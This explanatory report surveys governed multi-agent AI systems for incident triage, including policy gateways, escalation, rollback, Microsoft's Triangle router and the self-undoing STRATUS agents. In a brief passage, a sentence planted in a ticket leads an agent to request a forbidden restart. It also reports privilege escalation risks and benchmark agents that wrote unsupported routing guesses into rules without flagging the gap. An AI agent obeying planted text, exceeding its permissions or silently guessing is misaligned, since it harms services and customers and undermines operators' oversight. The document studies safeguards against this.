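# Governed multi-agent systems for IT operations and incident triage

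## Incident response, and what it means to govern agents that do it

Incident response is the work of restoring an online service after it breaks. A large service consists of many small programs that call one another over a network, each with its own releases and often its own team. An incident is a period in which the service fails, or is about to fail, to meet its operating targets, such as completing nearly all payments within two seconds. When an alert fires, an on-call engineer has to respond, whatever the hour. The discipline of keeping such services running is called site reliability engineering (SRE), and it relies on telemetry, which is the logs, metrics and request traces that a running system produces. Companies now give parts of this job to groups of AI agents, so they must decide how much the agents may change in a running system and how to stop an agent that is wrong.

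### One incident, from alert to recovery

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, survey the field of AIOps (machine learning applied to IT operations) and give a short example. A team releases a new version of a payment service that keeps objects in a cache, which holds data in memory for quick reuse, with no size limit. As memory fills up, the program pauses more and more often to reclaim it, so payment calls slow down. The checkout service, which is waiting for those calls, times out and sends them again. The retries add load to a service that already cannot keep up, and latency, the time a request takes, climbs until it exceeds the target.

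The first step is detection, in which a monitor compares latency with its target and raises an alert. Next comes triage, in which someone has to decide whether the alert is real, group it with other alerts from the same fault, judge how serious the problem is and pick a team to handle it. Here customers see a slow checkout, but the checkout team is probably the wrong pick because it will find nothing broken in its own code.

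Diagnosis is the search for the cause. Zhao and colleagues treat localization, which ranks the places where the fault might be, as a separate stage. They define a root cause as the earliest condition in the causal chain on which an operator could have acted. By that definition, the release's configuration is the cause, the latency alert is a symptom and the abandoned orders are the impact. The retries are harder to classify. They add much of the load, and an operator could have capped them, so a thorough diagnosis would probably list them as a cause too; the survey allows for several causes acting jointly.

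Mitigation is any action that restores service. An engineer could restart the payment service, which empties the cache and lowers latency, but memory then starts to fill again and the alert later returns. Reversing the release removes the cause, though the incident is not over until latency is within its target and the queues of delayed work have drained. Afterward, the team applies what it learned by adding a test that fails if the cache has no limit, monitoring memory growth, or correcting the runbook, the written instructions for handling a known kind of incident.

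In practice, mitigation often comes before diagnosis. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of its SRE handbook, warns engineers against looking for the root cause first in a major outage. It advises them to divert traffic, shed load or switch off parts of the system, and save the logs for later. *Dear researchers* (Hochstein, 2026), written by a practising reliability engineer, also distinguishes incident response from debugging. It says that engineers in an incident undo a recent change merely because the trouble began around the time it went out, which would be far too little evidence for debugging. An engineer on the payment incident might well reverse the release within ten minutes and learn about the cache the next day.

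Figures from Microsoft fit this account. *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, by Wang, Bansal and colleagues, describes a study of Microsoft Teams in which bugs in code or configuration caused about 40% of incidents. According to the slides *How to fight production incidents* (2023), the most common remedy in the study was reversing a change (22.4%). Code fixes (7.9%) and configuration fixes (13.2%) together made up about a fifth, so nearly four incidents in five ended without anyone repairing code or configuration. Engineers call reversing a release a generic mitigation because it helps with a wide variety of outages, as O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* explains. An agent with a handful of such remedies could end incidents whose cause it never found, but it could also, like the restart, hide the cause for an hour.

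### Why the work is hard to automate

A script could reverse the last change if the telemetry always pointed to the right one, but the telemetry has gaps. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes them. Logs hold local detail, but their formats are inconsistent. Metrics are regular and easy to collect, but very different failures can produce similar numbers. Traces follow a request from service to service, but systems keep only a sample of them and some services record none. A more capable model does not close these gaps, because it cannot recover missing measurements through reasoning.

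A missing metric can delay the diagnosis of an outage, as it did at the social network Bluesky. *April 2026 Outage Post-Mortem* (Calabro, 2026) is an account by the engineer who traced the fault. A new internal service was sending fewer than three requests a second, which looked harmless on a chart, but some of those requests asked for 15,000 to 20,000 posts at once. One piece of code lacked a limit on parallel work, so each large request opened a large number of connections to the cache, and the machine ran out of ports, the numbered slots that network connections need. Every kind of cache then reported errors, including those unrelated to the fault. Bluesky had no metrics broken down by client, which would have singled out the new service. The first alert came on a Saturday, and the engineers stabilised Bluesky with a workaround on Monday, then found and fixed the cause on Wednesday.

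Symptoms can also appear far from the fault and suggest a different problem. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes a failure at a company that carries traffic for many websites. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that the traffic-handling software reads, and the software crashed on any file above a fixed limit. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, at first sometimes correctly and sometimes not, so the whole network failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. Engineers suspected an attack. They spent about an hour and a half working on a storage service that was failing only because the traffic-handling software was crashing. They first limited accounts and manipulated traffic, then routed the service around the fault, which reduced the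 damage. Restoring an earlier copy of the file ended the main outage at 14:30, three hours after it began. A backlog of logins, made larger by retries, then overwhelmed the customer dashboard for most of another hour, much as the checkout retries overwhelmed the payment service.

Nobody at such a company understands the whole system. Hochstein points out that dividing software among teams reduces what each engineer must know, but that incidents cut across those divisions. Google studied how its engineers debug distributed systems and found that bigger incidents involve more people, and that communication and handoffs between teams then matter more. In the payment incident, the person who knows that checkout retries three times may never have spoken to the person who knows that the payment cache is new.

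A repair can also make an incident worse. A restart would have given the payment team some time, but at Bluesky it deepened the failure because connections left over from the old process still occupied the ports that the new one needed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a longer chain of failures in October 2025. A timing fault in the company's automation emptied the network address record of DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but the incident lasted more than fourteen. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had fallen so far behind that its tasks expired before they could finish and had to be queued again. No recovery procedure existed for that state, and engineers tried several remedies before they cleared it by slowing intake and restarting selectively. Later,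 health checks began to fail on healthy machines. Automatic failover followed its rules correctly, but because its inputs were wrong, it took working capacity out of service until engineers switched it off.

Hochstein doubts that AI tools have changed much here, because they add one more signal to many ambiguous ones. They are sometimes right and sometimes far off, and their output gives little sign of which. This is one practitioner's judgement from June 2026, and no measurement backs it. But it suggests that, to be useful to a tired on-call engineer, an agent has to offer a diagnosis together with evidence the engineer can check quickly.

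### From scripts to agents

Operators have automated parts of this work for decades, beginning with fixed rules and scripts for known repairs. Researchers in autonomic computing proposed systems that would configure and repair themselves through a loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution, a goal that today's agents revive. According to Zhao and colleagues, machine-learning detectors came next, turning telemetry into anomaly scores that an engineer still had to interpret. Later methods added a map of service dependencies to trace a symptom back towards its source, though most still ran the same steps on every incident. Language models were first used as advisers. Wang and colleagues describe a test on more than 40,000 Microsoft incidents in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models proposed causes and remedies from only an incident's title and summary; over 70% of the on-call engineers asked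 rated the usefulness of the advice at three or more out of five. Those models could not look anything up, but systems with tools can, and they use what they find to decide what to look up next.

An agent here is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing and using tools. A tool might be a log search, a query to the deployment records or a command that restarts a server. Given the payment alert, an agent could query traces, see that checkout spends its time waiting for payments, look up recent payment releases, and compare memory use before and after the newest one. If memory use were the same, the agent would have to look for another cause. A specialist agent is restricted to one role, one team's knowledge or one set of tools. An orchestrator is the program or agent that assigns work to specialist agents and collects their results.

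Specialist agents can divide the payment incident by stage, by team or by type of telemetry. If they divide it by stage, one agent groups the alerts and picks an owner, another investigates, and a third carries out the repair. This makes permissions simple, since only the last agent needs any power to change things, but an error in triage can mislead the later agents. If the first agent labels the incident a checkout fault, for example, the second may never see the payment release. If they divide it by team, a checkout agent and a payment agent each hold their own team's runbooks and service history. Each can rule its own service in or out with some authority, but the orchestrator has to notice that the checkout agent's "payments are slow" and the payment agent's "traffic is unusually high" are symptoms of the same loop. If they divide it by type of telemetry, one agent finds the memory growth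 in the metrics, another finds the slow call in the traces, and a third finds the repeated requests in the logs, but none of them can explain the incident alone.

Zhao and colleagues think using several agents is justified when their data, tools, permissions or checking duties differ. Agents that share the same context tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds no evidence. For example, three copies of a model that all read the same checkout dashboard would probably all identify checkout as the cause of an incident.

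### What makes a system governed

A system is governed when software outside the model enforces the limits on what an agent can do. A company can also write a limit into the agent's instructions, such as "never restart the payment database", and this usually works. But the model receives those instructions as text, along with the log lines, tickets and runbooks that the agent reads as it works. A stale runbook, or a sentence that an attacker has planted in a ticket, can lead the model to request the restart anyway. In a governed system, the software blocks that request regardless of why the model made it.

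Bilal and colleagues write this boundary as a function, g(a, E, Π, I), whose value is 0 or 1. The input a is the action that the agent requests, E is the record of every tool call so far with its result, Π is the company's policy, and I is a set of conditions that must always hold, such as a minimum number of payment servers in operation. The action runs only if the value is 1, and the agent must have no other route to the production system. The model's confidence is not an input, so becoming surer of a diagnosis through further investigation does not widen the agent's permissions.

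Such a gate can confirm that an earlier payment release exists and that policy permits a return to it, but those checks do not show whether the newest release caused the slowdown. A gate that works from stale data may also approve a harmful action. Bilal and colleagues offer their scheme as a template for design and reporting, and do not suggest that deployed systems already satisfy it. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agentic AI with partner agencies from five countries. The risks it named include privilege escalation (an agent gaining rights that nobody meant it to have) and gaps in accountability.

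Four mechanisms provide most of the governance. One is routing, which sends an incident or subtask to a particular team or agent and so also determines which permissions apply. For example, a checkout agent that receives the payment incident can reduce the retries, which would help, but it cannot change the release.

A policy gateway is software that sits between the agents and the production systems and uses fixed rules to allow, block or hold each action an agent requests. It might let any agent read memory metrics, hold a request to roll back the payment release until a person approves it, and block any request to delete payment records.

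Escalation passes a decision to a human or another authority. Bilal and colleagues want mechanical triggers for it, including an exhausted budget of time or tool calls, missing evidence, a refusal at the gate, and observations that keep contradicting one another. In their design, the person receiving the case gets the proposed change, the completed checks, a rollback plan, and pointers to the evidence, rather than a chat transcript.

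Rollback returns a system to its state before a change. In the payment incident, rollback is the repair. It also lets software reverse a governed agent's own action if latency gets worse afterwards. Rollback works only if the previous state still exists, and it does not bring back the abandoned orders. Careful operators therefore also limit the blast radius, which is the number of machines, services or customers that an action could harm, by trying a change on a small part of the system first. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a caching change at YouTube that seemed safe but went out everywhere at once and crippled the site for 13 minutes.

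### Four levels of authority

A system's authority level is how much it may do. Zhao and colleagues define it by the strongest action the system takes without a new human decision. They place detectors that only score the data they receive below the lowest level in the table.

| Level | What the system may do | In the payment incident | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Retrieve, summarise and recommend | Suggests a look at recent payment releases | Choose the evidence, decide and act |
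| Investigate read-only | Choose and run its own queries | Matches the memory growth to the new release | Judge the conclusion and make every change |
| Act with approval | Prepare a specific action and run it once a person agrees | Prepares the rollback and waits | Approve or refuse the action |
| Act alone within set limits | Run reversible actions from a list approved in advance | Rolls back a few servers, checks latency, then continues or stops | Set the limits, review exceptions and hold the off switch |

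The number of agents and the quality of their prose don't affect a system's level of authority. Ten specialist agents that debate a fixed bundle of evidence are still only advising, so they have less authority than a crude program that restarts servers on its own. The large step is from the second level to the third, where mistakes harm customers instead of wasting an engineer's time. Of the 22 published systems that Zhao and colleagues audit, 20 stay below the third level.

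Each level needs its own safeguards. An adviser should cite its sources and state its uncertainty. An investigator needs a query budget, an audit log and a rule for when to stop. An agent that acts with approval needs to preview each action, check its preconditions and have a tested way to undo it. An agent that acts independently needs a trial on a small part of the system, a check afterwards that the service has recovered, and an off switch. Approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because people tend to accept a fluent diagnosis without checking the evidence, and an engineer who approves every rollback within seconds is in effect letting the system act independently. A company can also grant an agent different levels of authority for different actions. The same agent might restart a payment server alone, need approval to reverse a release and have no way to alter the database. Zhao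 and colleagues expect higher authority to come mostly through many narrow permissions like these rather than through one general operator.

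## Triangle at Microsoft: routing an incident to the right team

Triangle is a Microsoft system that gives each engineering team its own agent and has the agents vote on which team should take an incident. Moving an incident between teams' queues changes nothing in the running service, but sending it to the wrong team makes customers wait longer, because that team has to show that its own software works before it can pass the incident on.

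### What a wrong assignment costs

In *Triangle*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 3,000 teams over 12 months. They found that median triage time and the amount of discussion among engineers both rose steeply with the number of hops, or transfers from one team to another. They call the rise exponential but plot triage time in unspecified units, so the chart doesn't show how many hours a hop adds.

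Other papers report that reassignment makes triage take ten times as long. One source of that figure is *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019), which studied 20 Microsoft services. It reported that between 4.11% and 91.58% of a service's incidents changed teams at least once, and that reassignment multiplied triage time by 10.16 on average. The multiple is suspect because, for every service, it equals one divided by the share of incidents that changed teams: 24.32 where the share was 4.11%, and 1.09 where it was 91.58%. This would happen if the study counted correctly assigned incidents as taking no time to triage, then compared the reassigned ones with the average of all incidents. If so, the multiple reflects only how rare reassignment was and doesn't measure delay.

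Gao, Yaseen and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence in *Scouts*, which analyses nine months of logs from Azure's physical networking team. Misrouted incidents took ten times as long to resolve, on average, as those that went straight to the responsible team. They acknowledge that some of that gap probably exists because hard incidents are both passed between teams more and slower to resolve. They estimate that perfect routing would shorten mitigation by 32% for low-severity incidents and 47.4% for medium ones, but by only 0.15% for the most severe, because every team joins those anyway. A better router would therefore do little to shorten an outage on the scale of Cloudflare's or Amazon's.

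Gao and colleagues also read 200 rerouted incidents to find out why they had been rerouted. In 122 of them, at least one team got involved because the failing system depended on its component, though the fault lay elsewhere. The payment incident is the reverse case, because the checkout team owns the system with the symptom, and that system depends on the one at fault. In 28 incidents, the customer's own configuration or workload caused the problem, which engineers discovered only after ruling out one internal team after another. A router that must always name an internal team can't route those incidents correctly.

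### Five suggestions and an engineer

Azure engineers have had automated help with routing incidents since October 2017. *DeepTriage* (Pham, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a service that combined 16 machine-learning models to suggest five teams for each incident, for an engineer to choose from. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 83% on three days of test incidents, but 74% on incidents that had needed at least two hops. Its top suggestion alone was much less reliable, because the developers had tuned the system to include the right team among the five.

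Pham and colleagues wanted to eventually remove the engineer from the process, but said the model's first choice would then have to be right, "because no human will intervene and correct the choice". In the meantime, some teams wrote their own routing rules and used the model's top suggestion only when no rule applied, which raised accuracy above 90%.

They also found limits that a better model would not remove. Some internal teams never deal with customers directly, so an incident has to pass through a customer-facing team even when everyone knows which team will fix it. In the training data, the first team to mitigate an incident was labeled as the correct one, but teams sometimes mitigate faults that belong to others. Triangle's production figures have the same problem because they count the team that finally resolved the incident as the correct one.

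### How Triangle chooses

Triangle replaces the list of five with a discussion among agents. An Analyzer agent first rewrites the incident report in the vocabulary that teams use to document their duties. It finds the important words with TF-IDF, a standard score that multiplies a word's count in one text by the logarithm of its rarity across all texts. If "cache" occurs in 5 of 1,000 team documents and "error" in 900, one mention of "cache" weighs about fifty times as much as one of "error". A language model then adds phrases describing the failure's location, its symptoms and the skills needed to repair it.

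A Decider agent next lists candidate teams from two sources. It scores past incidents on how closely their wording matches the new one, from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions), and takes the teams that handled the closest matches. It also has a language model match the incident against short summaries of the team documents, which can find a team with little incident history. The Decider ranks the combined list using fuller versions of the documents and invites the top few teams to a discussion. Engineers set the number of teams invited.

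Each invited team has a Team Manager agent. The agent picks out times and component names from the report, writes queries for its own team's monitoring database and summarises the results. After all the agents share their findings, each votes for one team in the group. A team with more than half the votes gets the incident.

If no team has a majority, the round fails. The Decider removes all the teams in that round from the immediate pool, adds their findings to the report and uses the team documents to find new candidates. It usually skips the search of past incidents so that the new evidence counts for more. Triangle stops after five rounds. The paper is inconsistent about what happens then: in one place the last vote decides, possibly with human engineers involved, and in another a human must take over.

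To apply the rules to the payment incident, suppose the Decider invites five teams: checkout, payments, database, network and login. A team needs three votes to win. In the last two rows, the fault is instead in a cache library that a separate, recently formed team maintains. That team has few past incidents and a vague document, and the Decider fails to invite it.

| Team at fault | First vote | What happens |
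|---|---|---|
| Payments | Payments 3, checkout 2 | Payments gets the incident, correctly |
| Payments | Payments 2, checkout 2, database 1 | No majority, so all five teams leave the pool, including payments |
| Cache library (not invited) | Payments 4, checkout 1 | Payments gets the incident, wrongly |
| Cache library (not invited) | Payments 2, checkout 2, network 1 | No majority, so the Decider looks for new teams |

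In the first row, the checkout agent detects that its calls are waiting on payments, the payments agent detects growing memory use, and the database agent finds its own queries healthy, so all three vote for payments. In the second row, there is less evidence, and the rule that prevents endless loops also excludes payments, the right answer. The paper does not specify whether payments could return in a later round.

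The last two rows have the same missing candidate but different outcomes. When four agents find memory growing in the payment service and vote for the payments team, Triangle assigns the incident and stops. A payments engineer then has to trace the problem to the library and reassign the incident by hand. When the vote splits, the findings go back to the Decider. If the cache library appears in a log line, the Decider can now invite that library's team, which may win the second round. The loop therefore corrects a bad list of candidates only when the agents disagree, and agents that run on the same model may well make the same mistake. An option to vote for "none of these teams" would help in the third row, but the paper doesn't describe one.

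A router can also pass over the right agent when it is available. In *EAIR* (2026), a study of groups of agents in business processes, agents bid for a review task by rating their own ability. Only one agent had the policy that the task required, and the router failed to choose it in 149 of 240 episodes. The study favours routing by independently assessed expertise over self-rating. Triangle's agents at least have to query their telemetry before they vote, which gives the group evidence beyond each agent's self-assessment.

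### What the tests found

Yu and colleagues tested Triangle on 15 months of resolved incidents from cloud services with hundreds of engineering teams, using the first 12 months as history and the last three as the test. They measured the percentage of incidents that reached the right team within a given number of attempts. They mainly compared Triangle with DeepCT, a neural network from 2019 that processes engineers' discussion of an incident in sequence. The last three rows of the table show ablations, versions of Triangle with one part removed.

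| System | 1 attempt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 54.7 | 70.4 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 91.7 |
| DeepCT | 43.4 | 54.6 | 60.4 | 64.4 | 67.6 |
| Triangle without the rewritten report | 49.1 | 62.2 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 86.1 |
| Triangle without negotiation | 42.8 | 54.6 | 63.4 | 67.5 | 70.4 |
| Triangle without telemetry queries | 49.6 | 60.1 | 61.7 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

The first attempt succeeds slightly more than half the time, and later attempts add 37 percentage points. Teams from a failed round leave the pool, so if the test applied that rule strictly, the right team was probably missing from the first group in most of the later successes. That would mean choosing the candidates causes more errors than the vote does.

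The comparison with DeepCT doesn't obviously favour Triangle, because DeepCT received the messages engineers had written about each incident, in order, while Triangle had to produce its own findings from telemetry. The other comparisons are less informative. They used four of DeepTriage's component models, each run separately, which were right on the first attempt between 3% and 14% of the time. The test included neither the complete DeepTriage service nor the combination of DeepTriage and hand-written rules that an Azure team would have had as its alternative to Triangle.

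Removing the telemetry queries lowers accuracy most by the fifth attempt. Without them, accuracy barely improves after the second attempt, because each new round brings new candidates but no new facts. Removing the negotiation, so that the Decider assigns incidents from its own ranking, lowers accuracy most on the first attempt. These results show that Triangle needs the evidence its agents collect, but it's less clear that it needs them to vote. Yu and colleagues did not test a version in which one agent reads all the findings and decides alone, which would be needed to settle this.

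The researchers also tested Triangle on public bug records from the Eclipse and Mozilla projects, where the task is to pick a developer. Triangle chose correctly in 63.2% of 200 cases, against 52.1% for DeepCT and 54.8% for the best of the older methods. With so few cases, sampling error alone is about seven points either way. The test was easier than routing incidents because it involved only 20 developers, whose duties the researchers summarised partly by hand, but harder because bug reports held less usable text than incidents do.

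The paper's abstract reports production results of "up to 97%" accuracy and a reduction of up to 91% in the time to engage the right team. These are the best results from two different teams. Yu and colleagues compared six teams over the three months before and after each adopted Triangle. Team F had 97% accuracy and cut its time to engage by 67%, while Team B cut its time by 91% with 82% accuracy. A simple average over the six teams gives about 88% accuracy and a 60% reduction, but the paper doesn't give the number of incidents each team handled, so the average across all incidents could differ.

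Teams with higher accuracy did not consistently gain more speed. Team A had 92% accuracy but gained only 18% in speed, while team D gained 72% with an accuracy of 64%, the lowest of the six. Monitoring tools wrote most of team D's reports from templates, which gave Triangle too little context. A system that is often wrong can still save time if incidents used to sit unread for hours, because a quick wrong guess followed by a correction may take less time than a slow correct one. Something else may also have changed at these teams, such as staffing or the kind of incidents they received, and the study had no comparison group without Triangle to rule this out.

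### Accept, reject or keep for an engineer

Microsoft's *Optimizing incident management with AIOps using the Triangle System* (March 2025), an Azure blog post, describes a simpler deployment under the same name. In Local Triage, a single agent triages one team's queue, while in Global Triage an orchestrator coordinates many such agents. Local Triage had been running since mid-2024, and in January 2025 six teams were using it and more than 15 others were joining. Microsoft reports that the agents were 90% accurate and that one team restored service 38% faster. The post gives no results for Global Triage, which resembles the voting system in the paper, and mainly describes its aims.

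So the 90% figure is for a single agent answering yes or no, which is much easier than picking one team out of hundreds. The figure is hard to judge without knowing how many incidents reach the right queue anyway. In half of the services that Chen and colleagues studied, more than 90% of incidents never changed teams, so an agent that accepted every incident there would have been right about nine times in ten. The 38% and 91% figures also aren't comparable, because Azure's 38% is based on the time until the team has mitigated the incident, while the paper's 91% is based on the time until the right team gets it.

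A Local Triage agent compares each incoming incident with its team's past incidents and troubleshooting guides. If it accepts the incident, it gives its reasons and an engineer reviews the case. If it rejects the incident, it can return it to the team that sent it, transfer it to a team named in the guides, or keep it in the queue for an engineer. Suppose the slow-checkout alert reaches the checkout agent. If the checkout guide covers slow calls to payments, the agent can transfer the incident. If it doesn't, an engineer should look at the incident, because the team that sent it might just send it back again if the agent returned it.

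A wrong transfer does more harm than a wrong acceptance, because it sends the incident away before anyone on the right team has seen it. A wrong acceptance wastes some of an engineer's time, but the engineer sees the incident and can correct the mistake. It would make sense to require stronger evidence for a transfer than for an acceptance, and to measure the two error rates separately. Microsoft's single figure of 90% does not separate them.

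Gatekeepers for individual teams are older than language-model agents. Gao and colleagues built one for Azure's physical networking team in 2020, with precision and recall of at least 98%. It used the team's monitoring data, whereas Local Triage uses past incidents and written guides. The researchers chose one gatekeeper per team because a single model for the whole cloud would need every team's monitoring data and would go out of date whenever any component changed. Teams could also adopt the system one at a time, and even those without a gatekeeper would receive fewer misrouted incidents.

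Microsoft does not appear to have published newer figures for Triangle since the paper. In 2026 it reported results for other systems, including Azure SRE Agent, a separate product that diagnoses incidents and automates responses. Microsoft says it runs more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and that they have mitigated over 35,000 incidents, but these figures don't measure how well Triangle routes. In November, Microsoft announced an Azure SRE Agent preview in which agents belonging to different teams can work together, so the problem of choosing between teams will come up there too.

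### Escalation as one of the router's choices

In the paper's version of Triangle, a human takes over only after repeated votes fail. Microsoft's public code, *Triangle*, adds a confidence score to each decision, and a person reviews any assignment that scores below a threshold. This could flag a narrow three-to-two vote for review, but it would help with a confident mistake only if the score reflected how often such votes are right.

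A router can instead have escalation as one of its options from the start. In *AgentGate*, Cheng, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a small router that first chooses one of four actions: call one agent, plan a sequence of several agents, answer directly, or escalate. If it chooses one of the first two, it then fills in which agents to call and with what arguments. Escalation means the request should not go ahead as usual, for reasons of safety, privacy, authorisation or policy.

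AgentGate separates this from asking a stronger model for help. The router scores its confidence in its choice of action and in the details separately, and uses the lower score. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.60 and the threshold is 0.80, the router passes the problem to a larger model in the cloud. The larger model makes the routing decision from scratch and may still escalate. Being better at routing therefore doesn't give the system any extra permission to act, just as the policy gate in the previous section ignored the model's confidence.

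The tests used requests such as ordering food, booking flights and hailing rides, so they provide little direct evidence about incidents. On 400 test requests, the best-balanced version of AgentGate chose the right action 94% of the time and escalated exactly the requests it should have. A simpler method that ranks agents by how well their descriptions match the request was better at choosing the agent (92% against 88%), but it missed a fifth of the cases that needed escalation. An ordinary tool-calling model caught every such case, but only 24% of its escalations were justified and only 24% of its actions were right, as would happen if it escalated everything. In a trial of 50 requests, the router caught 92% of necessary escalations with help from the larger model, down from 100% without it.

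AgentGate's definition of escalation is too narrow for incident triage because it covers only forbidden or sensitive requests. When no agent fits, the router answers directly, and if its first step fails but some candidates are available, a fallback rule normally calls one of them. An incident with no known owner is not forbidden, so AgentGate would not reliably send it to a human.

Agents are bad at recognising that situation unaided. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) tested seven AI models that each built a customer-support agent from a company's documents. In one version of the documents, the researchers deleted the rule on which team handles exports of audit logs and left a note that the ownership decision was pending. Each agent then handled ten such tickets. Only 8 of the 70 attempts passed, and 57 sent the ticket to the same team, a plausible choice that the documents did not support. Five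 of the models, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, failed on all ten tickets. The models had introduced the error while building the agents, when they took a contact from a page about urgent alerts and wrote it in as the routing rule. An engineer could have found the guess by reading the agent's routing rules before it went live.

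## STRATUS: specialist agents that can undo their own changes

STRATUS is a research system whose agents repair a failing cloud service without asking anyone, and reverse their own changes when a repair doesn't work. A wrong command from STRATUS can make an incident worse, not just delay it as a wrong vote in Triangle does. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a rule called Transactional No-Regression, under which no finished repair may leave the service measurably worse than the agents found it. They tested the system on practice services with no real customers.

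### Four agents in a fixed order

The detection agent reads telemetry and reports problems. The diagnosis agent looks for the faulty component and the cause, starting from request traces that ended in errors. The mitigation agent plans a repair, breaks it into commands and runs them, and the undo agent reverses those commands if the repair fails. Only the mitigation and undo agents may change the system. If either of the other two requests a change, the software that carries commands to the system blocks it.

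A state machine, ordinary code that lists the possible steps and what may follow each, determines which agent runs next. Detection leads to diagnosis and then to mitigation. If a repair fails, the undo agent runs, the diagnosis agent looks at fresh traces, and the mitigation agent starts again with a written summary of what went wrong. The agents don't vote or debate as Triangle's do. In the experience of Chen and colleagues, debate doesn't suit work that must be quick and open to reasoning about its safety. The fixed order ensures that two agents never change the system at the same time.

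The practice services run on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. An operator describes the desired state, such as three payment servers on version 12, and Kubernetes starts and stops programs until the running system matches it. STRATUS saves the current description before each change and undoes changes by restoring the saved descriptions in reverse order. If the agent raised a limit from 2 to 4 and then to 8, undo sets it to 4 and then to 2.

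Filters check the mitigation agent's commands before they run and block interactive sessions, chained commands and the deletion of a whole namespace (a named group of components). Where Kubernetes allows it, STRATUS first does a dry run, which checks a command without carrying it out. It blocks actions that can't be undone or replaces them with ones that can, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

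The undo agent is a language model. In a run that Chen and colleagues publish in full, its instructions are to call a rollback tool until nothing remains to reverse. A loop in ordinary code could do this without the risk of stopping early. The researchers kept the agent because they hope a model can later choose which changes to reverse.

### Repairs as transactions

In a database, a transaction is a group of changes that takes effect as a whole or not at all. Applying the idea to repairs requires a way to tell whether a repair made things worse, so Chen and colleagues define the severity of a system state s as

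μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, but the paper doesn't give their values. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite.

A transaction is a sequence of at most 20 commands that the mitigation agent runs as one repair. STRATUS records the system's state before the first command, runs all the commands, and measures severity again. It commits (keeps) the repair if the system is still up and severity is no higher than before. Otherwise it aborts the repair, and the undo agent restores the recorded state.

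STRATUS judges a repair only by its end state, so it can make repairs that have to raise severity at first. In one of the paper's examples, an agent stops every copy of a program, patches it and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 22 and then falls to 11, so the repair is kept. If the patch is bad, severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and undo returns it to 15. Checking severity after every command would have blocked both repairs at the first step, along with most restarts.

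STRATUS guarantees that whenever no transaction is in progress, severity is at most b, its level when the detection agent first reports the failure. The proof is by induction. Severity starts at b, and reading the system doesn't change it. A committed repair leaves severity no higher than it was before the repair, and an aborted one returns it to exactly that level. STRATUS takes no other kind of step, so the bound holds after each one. This limits harm but doesn't guarantee recovery, because STRATUS also keeps repairs that don't reduce severity.

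Chen and colleagues state three assumptions. One is that only one agent at a time can change the system. A second writer could raise severity between transactions, when nothing checks it, and a measurement after a repair would no longer show what the repair did. Another is faithful undo, which means that undo restores the recorded state exactly. Otherwise, severity could be at any level after an aborted repair. The paper presents the ability to undo every failed repair as a result of the rule, but the proof assumes it.

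The remaining assumption is the bounded risk window, which limits each repair to K commands. The proof uses this limit only to ensure that each repair ends, because the guarantee doesn't cover a repair in progress. Any finite limit would do. The researchers set K to 20 because success rates levelled off after about 15 steps, but that doesn't indicate how much damage 20 commands can do.

### A failed repair, then a good one

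The payment incident is an example of how the rule works. All the numbers are illustrative, including the weights of 1 for an alert, 5 for a broken commitment and 3 for an unhealthy machine.

| Moment | Alerts | Broken commitments | Unhealthy machines | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS finds the failure | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 + 10 + 3 = 17 |
| After the first repair | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 + 15 + 9 = 31 |
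| After undo | 4 | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| During the second repair | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 + 15 + 3 = 23 |
| After the second repair | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagnosis agent first identifies checkout, where customers see the errors, as the cause. The mitigation agent raises checkout's retries from three to six to let more payments eventually go through. The extra calls overload the payment service and severity rises to 31, above the initial 17, so the undo agent sets the retries back to three. The diagnosis agent looks again, with a note that more retries made things worse, and traces the errors to the new payment release. Reversing the release raises severity to 23 while the servers restart, but it then falls to 1, so STRATUS keeps the change. The other agents see severity only between repairs, when it is 17, 17 and 1.

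### When the assumptions fail

STRATUS's single-writer lock binds only its own agents. Engineers, release scripts and another team's agents can change the same service without holding the lock. Suppose an engineer switches off checkout's retries during the first repair, which is a sensible emergency step. Because the backlog is still draining, STRATUS measures a severity of 20, aborts and restores the saved description with its three retries, which undoes the engineer's fix. If the backlog had drained before STRATUS measured severity, STRATUS would have kept its own repair because of an improvement the engineer made.

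Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't handle several writers at once. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each agent task an identifier that every tool records with its writes, so that an orchestrator can reverse only that task's changes. This would help when two writers change different things, but if both have changed the retry setting, someone still has to decide which value is right.

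A failing service also changes on its own, but the proof relies on its state staying fixed while agents read it. The payment cache keeps growing during diagnosis, so severity might rise from 17 to 20 before any agent acts. A repair that then lowers it to 19 passes the commit test but leaves severity above b. The guarantee as stated therefore holds only if nothing except STRATUS can raise severity.

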